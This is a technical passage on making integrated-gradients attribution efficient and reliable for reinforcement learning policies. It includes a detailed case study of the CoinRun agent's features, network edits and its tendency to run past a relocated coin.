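*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports how long seven attribution methods took to explain reinforcement learning agents on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9 processor. In Lunar Lander, where each observation is eight numbers, all seven took less than 0.15 seconds per observation. Five of the methods were also timed on Breakout frames. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, was the fastest at 0.234 seconds, so integrated gradients took longer. In a basketball game with 520 input numbers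 and 52 actions, GradientSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with ideas from Shapley values, averaged around 10 seconds.

Graphics processors are much faster. In *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023) computed a plain gradient map for a driving policy in 0.0021 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The input was a 128 by 128 colour image, which has four times as many pixels as a CoinRun frame. At that speed, without batching, 10,000 evaluations would take 21 seconds, 500,000 would take about 17 minutes and 10 million would take just under six hours.

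Integrated gradients are practical for a small policy if nobody needs the results immediately. They are harder to use for monitoring a policy while it runs. The driving policy received a new image every 0.05 seconds, and 50 gradient evaluations in sequence would take 0.105 seconds, so the maps would fall behind. The amount of compute also matters for very large networks and for studies that follow many agents through training.

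### Setting the number of steps

In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with the sum

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where k runs from 1 to m. This divides the path into m equal steps and evaluates the gradient at the end of each one. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total attribution within 5% of F(x) − F(x′). For a translation model they used 100 to 1,000, because that network was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to check the total and increase m if it is too far off. More recent choices fall in the same range: Xing and colleagues used 50 steps for their policies, and Myana and colleagues used 200 for image classifiers.

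A percentage is a poor measure of error when the output barely differs between the baseline and the input. If the value estimate is 0.80 at the baseline and 0.81 at the input, a numerical error of 0.01 is 100% of the difference, although it may not matter in practice. An absolute limit, such as 0.05 in log-odds, is more sensible then.

The total can also be right when the individual attributions are wrong. This can happen in the earlier example, F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The path consists of the points (2α, α), and the exact attributions are 2 and 1.

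With m = 10, the formula uses α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, which average 0.55. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, so x₂ gets an attribution of 1.1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is α, plus 1 wherever x₁ is below 1, which is true at only four of the ten points. At α = 0.5, x₁ is exactly 1, and software that computes min(x₁, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) gives that term a derivative of 0. The average is 0.55 + 0.4 = 0.95, and multiplying by 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 1.9. The errors of −0.1 for x₁ and +0.1 for x₂ cancel, so the total is exactly 3.

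| Where each step evaluates the gradient | m | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| End | 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Start | 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle | 11 | 1.91 | 1 | 2.91 |
| Exact integral | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With only two steps, the features tie at 1.5 each, so even their ranking is lost, but the total still passes the 5% check. Evaluating the gradient at the start of each of ten steps gives errors of the same size as evaluating it at the end, but both are negative, and the total fails the check.

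*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), which studies graph neural networks, proves that the error in the total equals the numerical error of the integral, and uses this to justify the check. However, the theorem covers only the integral of all the features' contributions added together. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that positive and negative errors partly cancel in the total, so its error is only a lower bound on the true error. The total can therefore be correct even when the sum has not converged, although a total that is far off does show that it has not. Errors have many more opportunities to cancel with 12,288 inputs than in the example with two.

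A more direct test is to increase m and see whether the attributions themselves change. If the program evaluates gradients at the end of each step, doubling m keeps all the old points. It can reuse their gradients, so going from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 steps takes 80 evaluations in total. If it evaluates gradients at the midpoint of each step, tripling m keeps all the old points.

If only the ranking of objects matters, it makes sense to stop increasing m once the ranking has stayed the same over two or three increases. In the example with end-of-step evaluation, x₁ ranks first from m = 3 onwards, but the attribution for x₂ does not come within 5% of its true value until m = 20. The required m also varies from case to case. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a language model with 128 baselines, settled on 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. The total of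 73,216 points is 28% of what 2,048 points for every baseline would have required, but it excludes the trial runs that showed which baselines needed more.

### Better placement of the steps

Evaluating the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end takes no extra compute. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the sum accurate to second order for sufficiently smooth functions, so doubling m cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half. In the worked example, ten midpoints give the exact answer because the midpoint rule is exact for straight lines and the kink falls between two steps. With 11, one midpoint lands on the kink, and the attribution for x₁ is 1.91. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so adding points may reduce the error more slowly than it would for smooth functions.

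Another approach is to take shorter steps where the gradient changes quickly. If g(α) is the gradient for one feature at position α, and the sum uses the value at the start of each step, Swain and Singhi show that the error is at most roughly

½ Σᵢ |g′(αᵢ)| (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)².

Because the step length is squared, shortening a step helps most where g′ is large. RiemannOpt estimates the average size of g′ from 200 photographs and finds the positions that minimise this bound. It then uses the same positions for every other photograph. In the paper's image classifier, the gradients change fastest at about a tenth of normal brightness, so RiemannOpt places many of the points there.

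The method was tested on about 40,000 photographs. The table gives the average error in the total attribution, as a percentage of F(x) − F(x′). Blur IG follows a path from a blurred picture to a sharp one.

| Method | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, equal steps | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| IG, RiemannOpt | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG, equal steps | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
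| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 27% | 12% | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Swain and Singhi claim to reduce the number of steps by up to a factor of four. Blur IG achieves this, with 16 optimised steps as accurate as 64 equal ones. For ordinary integrated gradients, 16 optimised steps are slightly less accurate than 32 equal ones, and at 128 steps optimising has almost no advantage. In the table, even 128 equal steps miss the 5% target on average. The error bound assumes that each step uses the gradient at its start, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a comparison with steps that use the gradient at their midpoints.

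Finding the positions takes about 25,600 evaluations, as many as computing 200 maps with 128 steps each. If using them saves 16 steps per map, it takes 1,600 maps to make up for that computation. A policy would need its own positions. Swain and Singhi attribute the early peak in their classifier to training on pictures of varying brightness, but many game-playing agents have only received frames at normal brightness.

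Bhat and Raychowdhury adapt the steps to each input. They divide the path into a few equal intervals, run a forward pass at each boundary, and give each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of the change in output across it. For example, if the output rises by 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 over the four quarters of the path, the square roots are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so 70 steps would be split into 45, 10, 10 and 5. Allocating steps in proportion to the change itself would give the last quarter less than one step.

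On a graphics processor, this method was 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast as using equal steps, at the same error in the total. The extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse because some intervals then received very few steps.

When applied to policies, this method may use too few steps where features have opposing effects. For example, as the frame brightens over one interval, an approaching saw might raise the logit for jumping by 2 while a low ceiling lowers it by 2. The output would not change over that interval, so the method would give it few steps, although both attributions depend on it. The error in the total might not reveal the problem, because errors in the two attributions can cancel.

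Integrated gradients can also be calculated exactly for policies built only from ReLUs and linear layers, with one gradient evaluation for each linear piece of the path. Swain and Singhi put the number at about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. The path may have far fewer pieces in a policy with only a few layers, in which case exact results on a handful of frames could help check how large m needs to be on the rest.

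### Computing fewer attributions

The nine CoinRun logits form 36 pairs, and each pair gives a contrast such as jumping versus running. Attributing every contrast separately for 1,000 frames at m = 50 would take 1.8 million evaluations. Because integrated gradients are linear, attributing the nine logits and subtracting the maps gives the same contrasts with 450,000 evaluations. Eight attributions are enough if each explains the difference between a logit and the same reference logit. The subtraction is exact even at a low step count, provided that all the maps use the same points on the path rather than steps chosen separately for each output.

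Because of linearity, analyses like the one by Dunion and Albrecht could also use much less compute. One can attribute a sum of the 50 numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight, instead of attributing each number and then combining the maps. For both sets of numbers, with five noise copies and m = 50, this takes 500 evaluations instead of 25,000. The result would differ from theirs because they squared the attributions and took absolute values before adding them up, so a pixel that raised one number and lowered another still appeared on the map. In a signed sum, these effects could cancel.

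Hidden-layer attribution also saves computation. If the path is a straight line between two sets of activations, the layers below the chosen layer run only once for the frame and once for the baseline. If those layers account for 80% of the network's arithmetic, fifty steps through the remaining layers take about as much computation as ten full gradient evaluations. Conductance saves less because it needs a full forward pass at every point on the path.

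Researchers can also analyse fewer frames. Computing plain saliency for all 1,000 frames and integrated gradients for the 100 most interesting ones would take 10,000 + 50,000 evaluations, 12% of the original 500,000. Selecting frames by gradient size is risky because saturated outputs have small gradients, and integrated gradients add the most on those frames. It is safer to include some frames where the gradient is small but the output differs a lot from the baseline. With a single fixed baseline, finding them takes 1,001 forward passes. Adding a random sample of the remaining frames shows what the selection missed.

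When only the average over many frames matters, each individual map can be rough. Three baselines, 20 noise copies and 50 path points make 3,000 combinations per frame and output. Instead of evaluating them all, one can draw a baseline, a noise pattern and a path position at random for each evaluation, as in expected gradients, and stop after 50 or 100. Random sampling converges slowly. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives an error proportional to 1/√m for m random samples, compared with 1/m for a regular sum when the model is smooth. Halving the error of random sampling therefore takes four times as many samples. Across 1,000 frames, however, independent errors largely cancel, and the average has about a thirtieth of the error of a single map. This works only for signed attributions, because taking absolute values before averaging turns the noise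 into a positive bias.

Myana and colleagues propose a way to get steadier maps without noise copies. At each step along the path, their method divides the change in output among the features using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ is a setting that controls how evenly the credit is spread. This needs no more evaluations than ordinary integrated gradients. On image classifiers, they report that the maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small input changes as those of the next-best method, while scores based on the ranking of pixels hardly differed from those of the strongest alternative.

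The weights are never zero, which is a serious drawback for explaining policies. If a network computes F = x₁ and ignores a second input x₂, the gradients are 1 and 0, but with τ = 3, the value that Myana and colleagues recommend, x₂ still gets 42% of the credit. This violates sensitivity (b), the dummy axiom. A higher τ makes the map even steadier, but only by making the features' shares of the credit more equal.

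### Replacing the path with a single pass

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the factor m because each needs only one backward pass per output, but they break some of the axioms. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the gradient using second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. On one task with a small language model, this gave a slightly lower error than integrated gradients with 35 steps (18.03% against 18.47%), using about as much compute as 10 steps. The correction would not help with the logits of a pure ReLU policy, whose second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks.

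A single pass saves the most computation in studies of whole training runs. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how much of an agent's saliency fell on each object in a game during training. They chose LRP as their main method because it takes less computation than perturbation and gives sharper maps than gradients. In their own version of Pong, LRP placed most of its relevance on the ball, paddles and scores, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation each placed more than 60% on the background.

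Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 inputs for every measurement. They ran LRP from the output to the last hidden layer, which has 512 units, and then from individual units to the pixels. To save time, they kept only the units that together accounted for 90% of the relevance. This could still take up to 513 backward passes per input, or 25,650 per measurement. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would raise that to almost 1.3 million, for each of 160 Atari agents at every stage of training they examined.

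An agent may really respond to the background, so the fact that LRP highlights objects is not in itself evidence that it is more accurate. The version of LRP used for the Atari games also discards negative contributions, so it cannot show evidence against an action. Beylier and colleagues therefore checked their main finding against the agents' behaviour. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn the value of each action, ended up with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, but the change had little effect on the others.

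They also repeated the analysis with plain gradients, SmoothGrad with 20 noise copies, and perturbation. All three again showed the DQN and QR-DQN agents relying heavily on bricks. Plain gradients were good enough for this coarse comparison, which averages over whole objects and many inputs. They may not be good enough for explaining a single decision, which involves no such averaging.

### Retraining the policy so that plain gradients are readable

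Xing and colleagues changed the policy instead of the attribution method, because they wanted attribution maps for a driving agent in real time. Perturbation maps looked good but took 0.97 seconds each, by which time the agent had received 19 more images. Plain gradients were fast enough but too noisy to read.

They first computed perturbation maps for a sample of the original policy's observations. They then trained a new network to match the original policy's action probabilities and to shrink the gradient at every pixel whose perturbation score was below a tenth of the highest score in the image. After training, a plain gradient map of the new policy looked much like a perturbation map of the old one and took only one backward pass.

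Preparing for the driving task required 2,500 perturbation maps, or about 40 minutes of computation at 0.97 seconds each, plus training. The new policies performed about as well as the originals and were much more robust to adversarial changes to the input.

Xing and colleagues scored the maps on a simple game in which a red agent has to fetch a green object. They assumed that the agent and the object were important and that empty squares were not, and measured how well each method separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Plain gradients of the original policy scored 0.840, integrated gradients with 50 steps scored 0.900, and perturbation scored 0.989. Plain gradients of the retrained policy scored 0.997. In this game, using 50 times as many gradient evaluations improved the score only modestly over plain gradients, although the scores depend on the assumption that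 a good policy ignores empty squares.

The maps describe the retrained network, which may reach the same decisions as the original in a different way. They are suitable if the retrained policy will drive the car, but not for finding out why the original policy crashed. The training objective also penalises only the gradient at the observed inputs, so a network can satisfy it by saturating around those inputs while still responding to larger changes in the same pixels. If the original perturbation maps missed one of two redundant saws, training would suppress the gradient there as well, and the error would carry over into every later map. One could look for such cases with little compute by running integrated gradients on a few dozen frames of the retrained policy.

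## A full analysis of one policy, the CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues needed only ten gradient evaluations per frame to analyse their CoinRun agent with integrated gradients. Their 2020 study used a network that is tiny by today's standards, but the analysis covers every step from computing attributions to editing the network and counting how often the edited agent fails. Other researchers later moved the coin to a different part of the level, and the agent's behaviour contradicted the most natural reading of its attribution maps.

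### The network and the choice of layer

The agent chooses among nine actions based on a single 64 by 64 image. Hilton and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion time steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy and the value function together. They started from IMPALA, a standard network design for game-playing agents, and changed it to make the network easier to analyse. For example, they removed the skip connections, so attributions to a single hidden layer can account for the entire output.

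Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve seemed to be the most important change. A convolutional layer applies the same set of small pattern detectors, called channels, at every position in the picture. With only five layers, most of the features that recognise objects ended up in the third, called layer 2b. The layers below it seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour patterns, and those above it mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues therefore used layer 2b for the whole analysis.

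Layer 2b has 32 channels. If the convolutions preserve the size of the picture, the one pooling step before this layer leaves 32 by 32 positions, or 32,768 activations in total. That is more to explain than the 12,288 input numbers, but the layer has the advantage that people can often name a channel, such as "buzzsaw" (the game's spinning saws).

### Ten points from zero to the actual activations

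Hilton and colleagues mainly attributed the value function, which is roughly the estimated chance of reaching the coin. Let A(x) be the activations of layer 2b for the observation x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). They rejected gradient × activation because, like gradient × input, it does not account for changes in sensitivity as the activations rise from zero. Instead, they used integrated gradients along the straight line from zero:

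attribution = A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where the multiplication is separate for each activation. They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Ten points is few compared with the usual 20 to 300, and they did not report how much the attributions changed with more.

The attributions sum to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is the value estimate at the baseline of zero activations. Hilton and colleagues chose this baseline partly because F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate, which supports their reading of positive attributions as good news and negative ones as bad news. If F(0) had been close to 0, the attributions for almost every frame would have had a large positive total, even when the agent was about to hit a saw.

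The attributions were concentrated in very few places. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels. To display the attributions, they spread each one over nearby positions, so that stronger attributions appeared as larger coloured patches. This made strengths easier to compare but locations less precise.

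### Turning 32 channels into a few objects

A map for each of 32 channels would still be hard to follow over a whole episode. To reduce the number, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers M by the product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ WH, with every entry of W and H at least 0.

They sampled a few thousand well-spaced observations from the agent's play and computed the attributions for each. The table M has one column per channel and one row for each position in each observation. Each row of H is a direction, a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the amount of each direction at each position. Because no entry can be negative, the factorisation can only build up each row of M by adding directions together, without using one to cancel another.

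Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first split each row into its positive and negative parts. For example, suppose that at one position channel 5 has an attribution of −0.03 and channel 9 has 0.01. The row for the positive part then contains 0.01 for channel 9, the row for the negative part contains 0.03 for channel 5, and all other entries are zero. The factorisation can find the same buzzsaw channel whether that channel raised or lowered the value estimate, and the software restores the signs for display.

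Most of the resulting directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the method mainly selected the most relevant channels. NMF on activations also produced meaningful directions. But with only a few directions, NMF on attributions usually gave more salient ones, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the output.

The factorisation produces directions without labels. To interpret them, Hilton and colleagues first tried to generate an image that activated each one as strongly as possible, starting from random noise and following the gradient. This works well for photograph classifiers, but beyond the first layer of this network it produced only featureless clouds of colour. They then looked for the game frames and positions that activated each direction most strongly, and labelled the directions by hand. In one frame, four directions were enough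 to pick out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

### Failures and false detections

The trained agent failed to complete about 1 in 200 levels. Hilton and colleagues examined a few of the failures and could usually find a reason. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted too far right to avoid the saw when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was about to land on moved out of view below the screen. These failures were often due to the network's lack of memory, and unlucky random draws from the policy also contributed. The accounts are plausible, but the cases were hand-picked. Replaying the first failure without the enemy, for instance, would test whether hiding the saw caused the collision.

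To find frames where the value estimate was wrong, they used generalised advantage estimation, a quantity that PPO already computes during training. It measures how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted, by adding up the prediction errors

δ = r + γV(next frame) − V(current frame),

with less weight on errors further in the future. An estimate that is wrong for a single frame stands out. If it drops from 94% to 85% and returns to 94% at the next step, the error in the odd frame is 0.999 × 0.94 − 0.85, or about 0.09, although the agent did nothing remarkable.

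The search found two cases in which the network detected an object that was not there. In the first, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one time step. The attributions pointed to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which had activated the coin feature. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The picture also contained a real buzzsaw, but the attribution at the character was larger.

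Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did. They are errors in the value function's forecast, and a search based on that forecast can miss frames where only the policy is wrong.

### Removing the buzzsaw feature

Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the network's weights. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the component along v from any list of channel activations and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. Since v was almost a single channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. It also sets the feature to zero, its baseline value, so the edit makes the same comparison as the attributions.

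They made a second agent without the feature for left-moving enemies and ran every version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, broken down by what the agent collided with.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
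| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. Removing the other feature mainly increased collisions with left-moving enemies, but also increased collisions with right-moving ones, possibly because enemies can turn around. Removing the features changed the agent's actions even though they came from attributions for the value function. This is not surprising, because the policy and value function share layer 2b.

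The last row shows how much the analysis missed. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by 12.39, or 39% as much. The edited agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues repeated the edit with further directions, but could not get this figure past about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. Some of the remaining information may be in channels that also serve another purpose. When they divided the layer's activations into 16 directions, they labelled one "buzzsaw obstacle" and another "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Removing the second would probably interfere with landing on platforms.

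The experiment supports the claim that the agent uses this feature to avoid buzzsaws. The label alone might suggest a stronger result, that the edit would make the agent blind to them. The experiment also does not show that integrated gradients were necessary, because Hilton and colleagues did not repeat it with features chosen by gradient × activation, which might also have picked out a channel this important.

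### Unexpected signs and outlier frames

Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but there were exceptions. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that the training levels contain correlated features, so training does not determine how the network should divide the credit between them.

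A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for each, 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, or 2 for the wall and none for the coin. Its forecasts on ordinary levels would be the same in all three cases, because the coin and the wall always appear together, but an accurate attribution method would give the wall a negative value in the second case. That value would correctly describe the network, but it would not mean that walls are bad for the agent.

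Attributions were also strange in frames where the network produced extreme outputs. In the frame where the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's character, most features had both large positive and large negative attributions. Much of the attribution in such frames often lay outside the directions that NMF had found, and the interface showed it separately as a "residual". One reason may be that NMF weighted every frame equally, so rare frames had little influence on the directions. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for the rest, but suggested that features might be interacting in more complicated ways than usual. The explanation of the drop from 94% to 85% comes from one of these frames, where attributions are hardest to interpret, so it is less certain than the coloured map makes it look.

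### Why varied levels may matter

The procedure worked much less well on an agent trained on only 100 fixed levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, which suggested that it had memorised how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to develop at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the positions of objects, and they found interpretable features in layer 2b, which represents those positions.

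To test this, they trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers judged whether each agent's eight features were interpretable. On average, they accepted 20% of the features at 100 levels, 13% at 300 and 84% at 100,000. Over the full range, the share of new levels the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%. The judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from the value graphs, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

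But training on varied levels does not guarantee that each object gets its own channel. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a master's project at the University of Cape Town, trained a similar five-layer network on unlimited levels of Heist, a maze game with three coloured keys and a gem. Some channels in the first layer specialised in particular objects, but in later layers the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths. When the researcher swapped the object at the end of a corridor, a channel's average activations followed almost the same course over time, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to separate mixed features, showed the same pattern.

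NMF might combine the keys and the gem into one direction in such a network, so removing that direction would not isolate any one of them. The project covered only one game and mostly one trained agent, but it suggests that the separate features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in CoinRun arise partly from the task.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Moving the coin in a CoinRun level separates it from the wall at the end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the far right of the level. They did this less often if even a small percentage of their training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated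 the result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level.

Hilton and colleagues' published agent also ran past the coin when Koch's team tested it on the modified levels. Its attribution maps for ordinary levels had shown coins raising the value estimate. Those maps only divided up the value estimate in levels where the coin was always at the end, but a reader could easily have concluded from them that the agent was trying to get the coin.

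Koch's team applied the same attribution and NMF tools to the modified levels. The coin generally no longer received a positive attribution. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly detected coins, but on modified levels several features responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers considered this inconclusive. They found a graph of the value estimate over one episode clearer. The estimate rose far more when the end wall came into view than when the coin did.

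### Hilton's criticism

Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but raised several problems with the attribution analysis. One was that the modified levels came from a later version of CoinRun, which lacks the two squares that show the agent's speed. The agent had trained on the original version, so the modified levels both moved the coin and removed the speed information, and the second change could have altered the activations throughout the network.

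The analysis had also used the modified levels to find the NMF directions and to compute the attributions, so the original coin direction might still have had some attribution, but too little for NMF to select it again. Hilton suggested finding the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on modified ones, which would show whether the coin's attribution had disappeared or only shrunk.

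If the coin's attribution had shrunk, the layers up to 2b might be responding less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might be giving that response less weight. With a zero baseline, an attribution is the activation multiplied by the average gradient, so one can compare each factor separately. For example, an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 0.01 give an attribution of 0.02. If the attribution falls to 0.005, the activation may have dropped to 0.5, or the average gradient to 0.0025. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

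Hilton's last point was that the example pictures used to label a feature show only its strongest responses, so coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins little weight. The "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature in the original study had a similar problem. All of its example pictures contained buzzsaws, but during play it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

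### Testing the value function and the policy separately

In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons that did not need attribution. They averaged the value estimate over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Averaging could hide effects that cancel between frames, but the result rules out a large, consistent bonus for the coin.

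They also made plain gradient maps of the value function, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. As in the 2020 study, the signs of the gradients were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate, so they considered only the size of each gradient. They concluded that the maps alone suggested that the wall mattered more than the coin, but could not show that the coin didn't matter.

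Their most informative experiment replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so a policy that agreed with it should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. Koch and colleagues inferred that the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to favour being at the wall. No attribution map of the value function could have revealed this difference. Attributing the difference between the logits for moving right and moving left would at least have analysed the policy's output, but only a modified level could show that the agent would continue past the wall.

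A network that predicts reward instead of choosing actions is not necessarily easier to interpret. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) describes networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward directly. They had low error on ordinary test data but badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations. In one experiment, Filan moved the character and the coin to the left of the picture, then altered the pixels to increase the predicted reward. The prediction rose from 9.8 to 1,217 in 128 steps, and random-looking pixels had by then filled almost the whole picture. Standard interpretability tools showed that the networks represented the relevant features poorly, but did not make clear what the networks computed instead.

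Changing the game directly can also test for combinations of features, which a single attribution per feature cannot show. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe in game states. In 95.61% of cases, the value estimate was highest when both were present. This takes four forward passes per state and no gradients, but the researcher has to know in advance which objects to change. In CoinRun, attribution suggested the buzzsaw feature as a candidate, and editing the network then showed how much the agent depended on it.

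## How integrated gradients fail

Hilton and colleagues could not fully explain the large opposing attributions that appeared in some CoinRun frames. Integrated gradients can produce misleading values even when the sum has converged and the attributions satisfy every axiom. Some of these failures come from the path between the baseline and the input, so plain saliency avoids them. Others affect any method that gives each feature a single number.

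### Frames that could never occur

Integrated gradients average the gradient over images between a baseline and the game frame being explained. The halfway image is the game frame at half brightness if the baseline is black, or a double exposure with each moving object half visible in two places if the baseline is another game frame. The agent never received such images during training, so training did little to determine how its network responds to them.

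As a result, two policies can behave identically in every frame of a game and still get different attributions. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always 0 or 1 in the game. One network computes x₁x₂ as its jump logit and another computes x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, so they agree on all four possible frames. At the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature ½ in the first network, but give x₁ 100/101 and x₂ 1/101 in the second. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two functions differ at values between 0 and 1, which never occur in the game.

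Plain saliency is also affected. It evaluates the network only at the real frame, but the derivatives depend on how the output changes just outside the set of real frames. In this example, the derivatives are (1, 1) for the first network and (100, 1) for the second.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes the same problem in genetics, where the straight path passes through combinations of gene variants with no support in real data. Rounding each value to a valid one does not solve the problem, because the combination may still be one that no person has. Drawing the baselines from real data, as expected gradients do, makes both ends of the path realistic but not the points in between. Hidden layers have a similar problem. The path Hilton and colleagues used includes activations at a tenth of their normal strength, and it may be that no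 real frame produces these.

One warning sign is that, partway along the path, the policy strongly prefers an action it prefers at neither end. Checking for this takes no extra computation, since the forward passes already produce all the logits.

A more thorough remedy is to replace the straight path with a curved one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* lists several methods, including Enhanced and Manifold Integrated Gradients, that move through the latent space of a generative model (the compressed descriptions from which the model can draw realistic pictures). To use them on a policy, researchers would have to train a generative model on the agent's frames and run it at every point on the path. The attributions would then also depend on the generative model, and one that draws small objects badly could distort the attribution to a coin.

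With access to the game's code, one could instead render the intermediate frames, for example by moving a saw closer in small steps. At each frame, one would multiply each pixel's gradient by its change since the previous frame, then sum these products over all frames to get the pixel's attribution. But rendered pixels change in jumps, so the attributions might not add up exactly to the change in output.

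### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by including the part of the path where the output is still changing, but they also include the part where it has stopped changing, which is often longer. The output's rate of change along the path is a sum with one term per feature, and large terms can cancel to zero. Suppose two pixels each brighten by 1 over the whole path, and their derivatives over the last 70% are 5 and −5. The output stays constant on that stretch, but one pixel gains an attribution of 3.5 and the other −3.5. The total is still correct, so the completeness check does not detect this.

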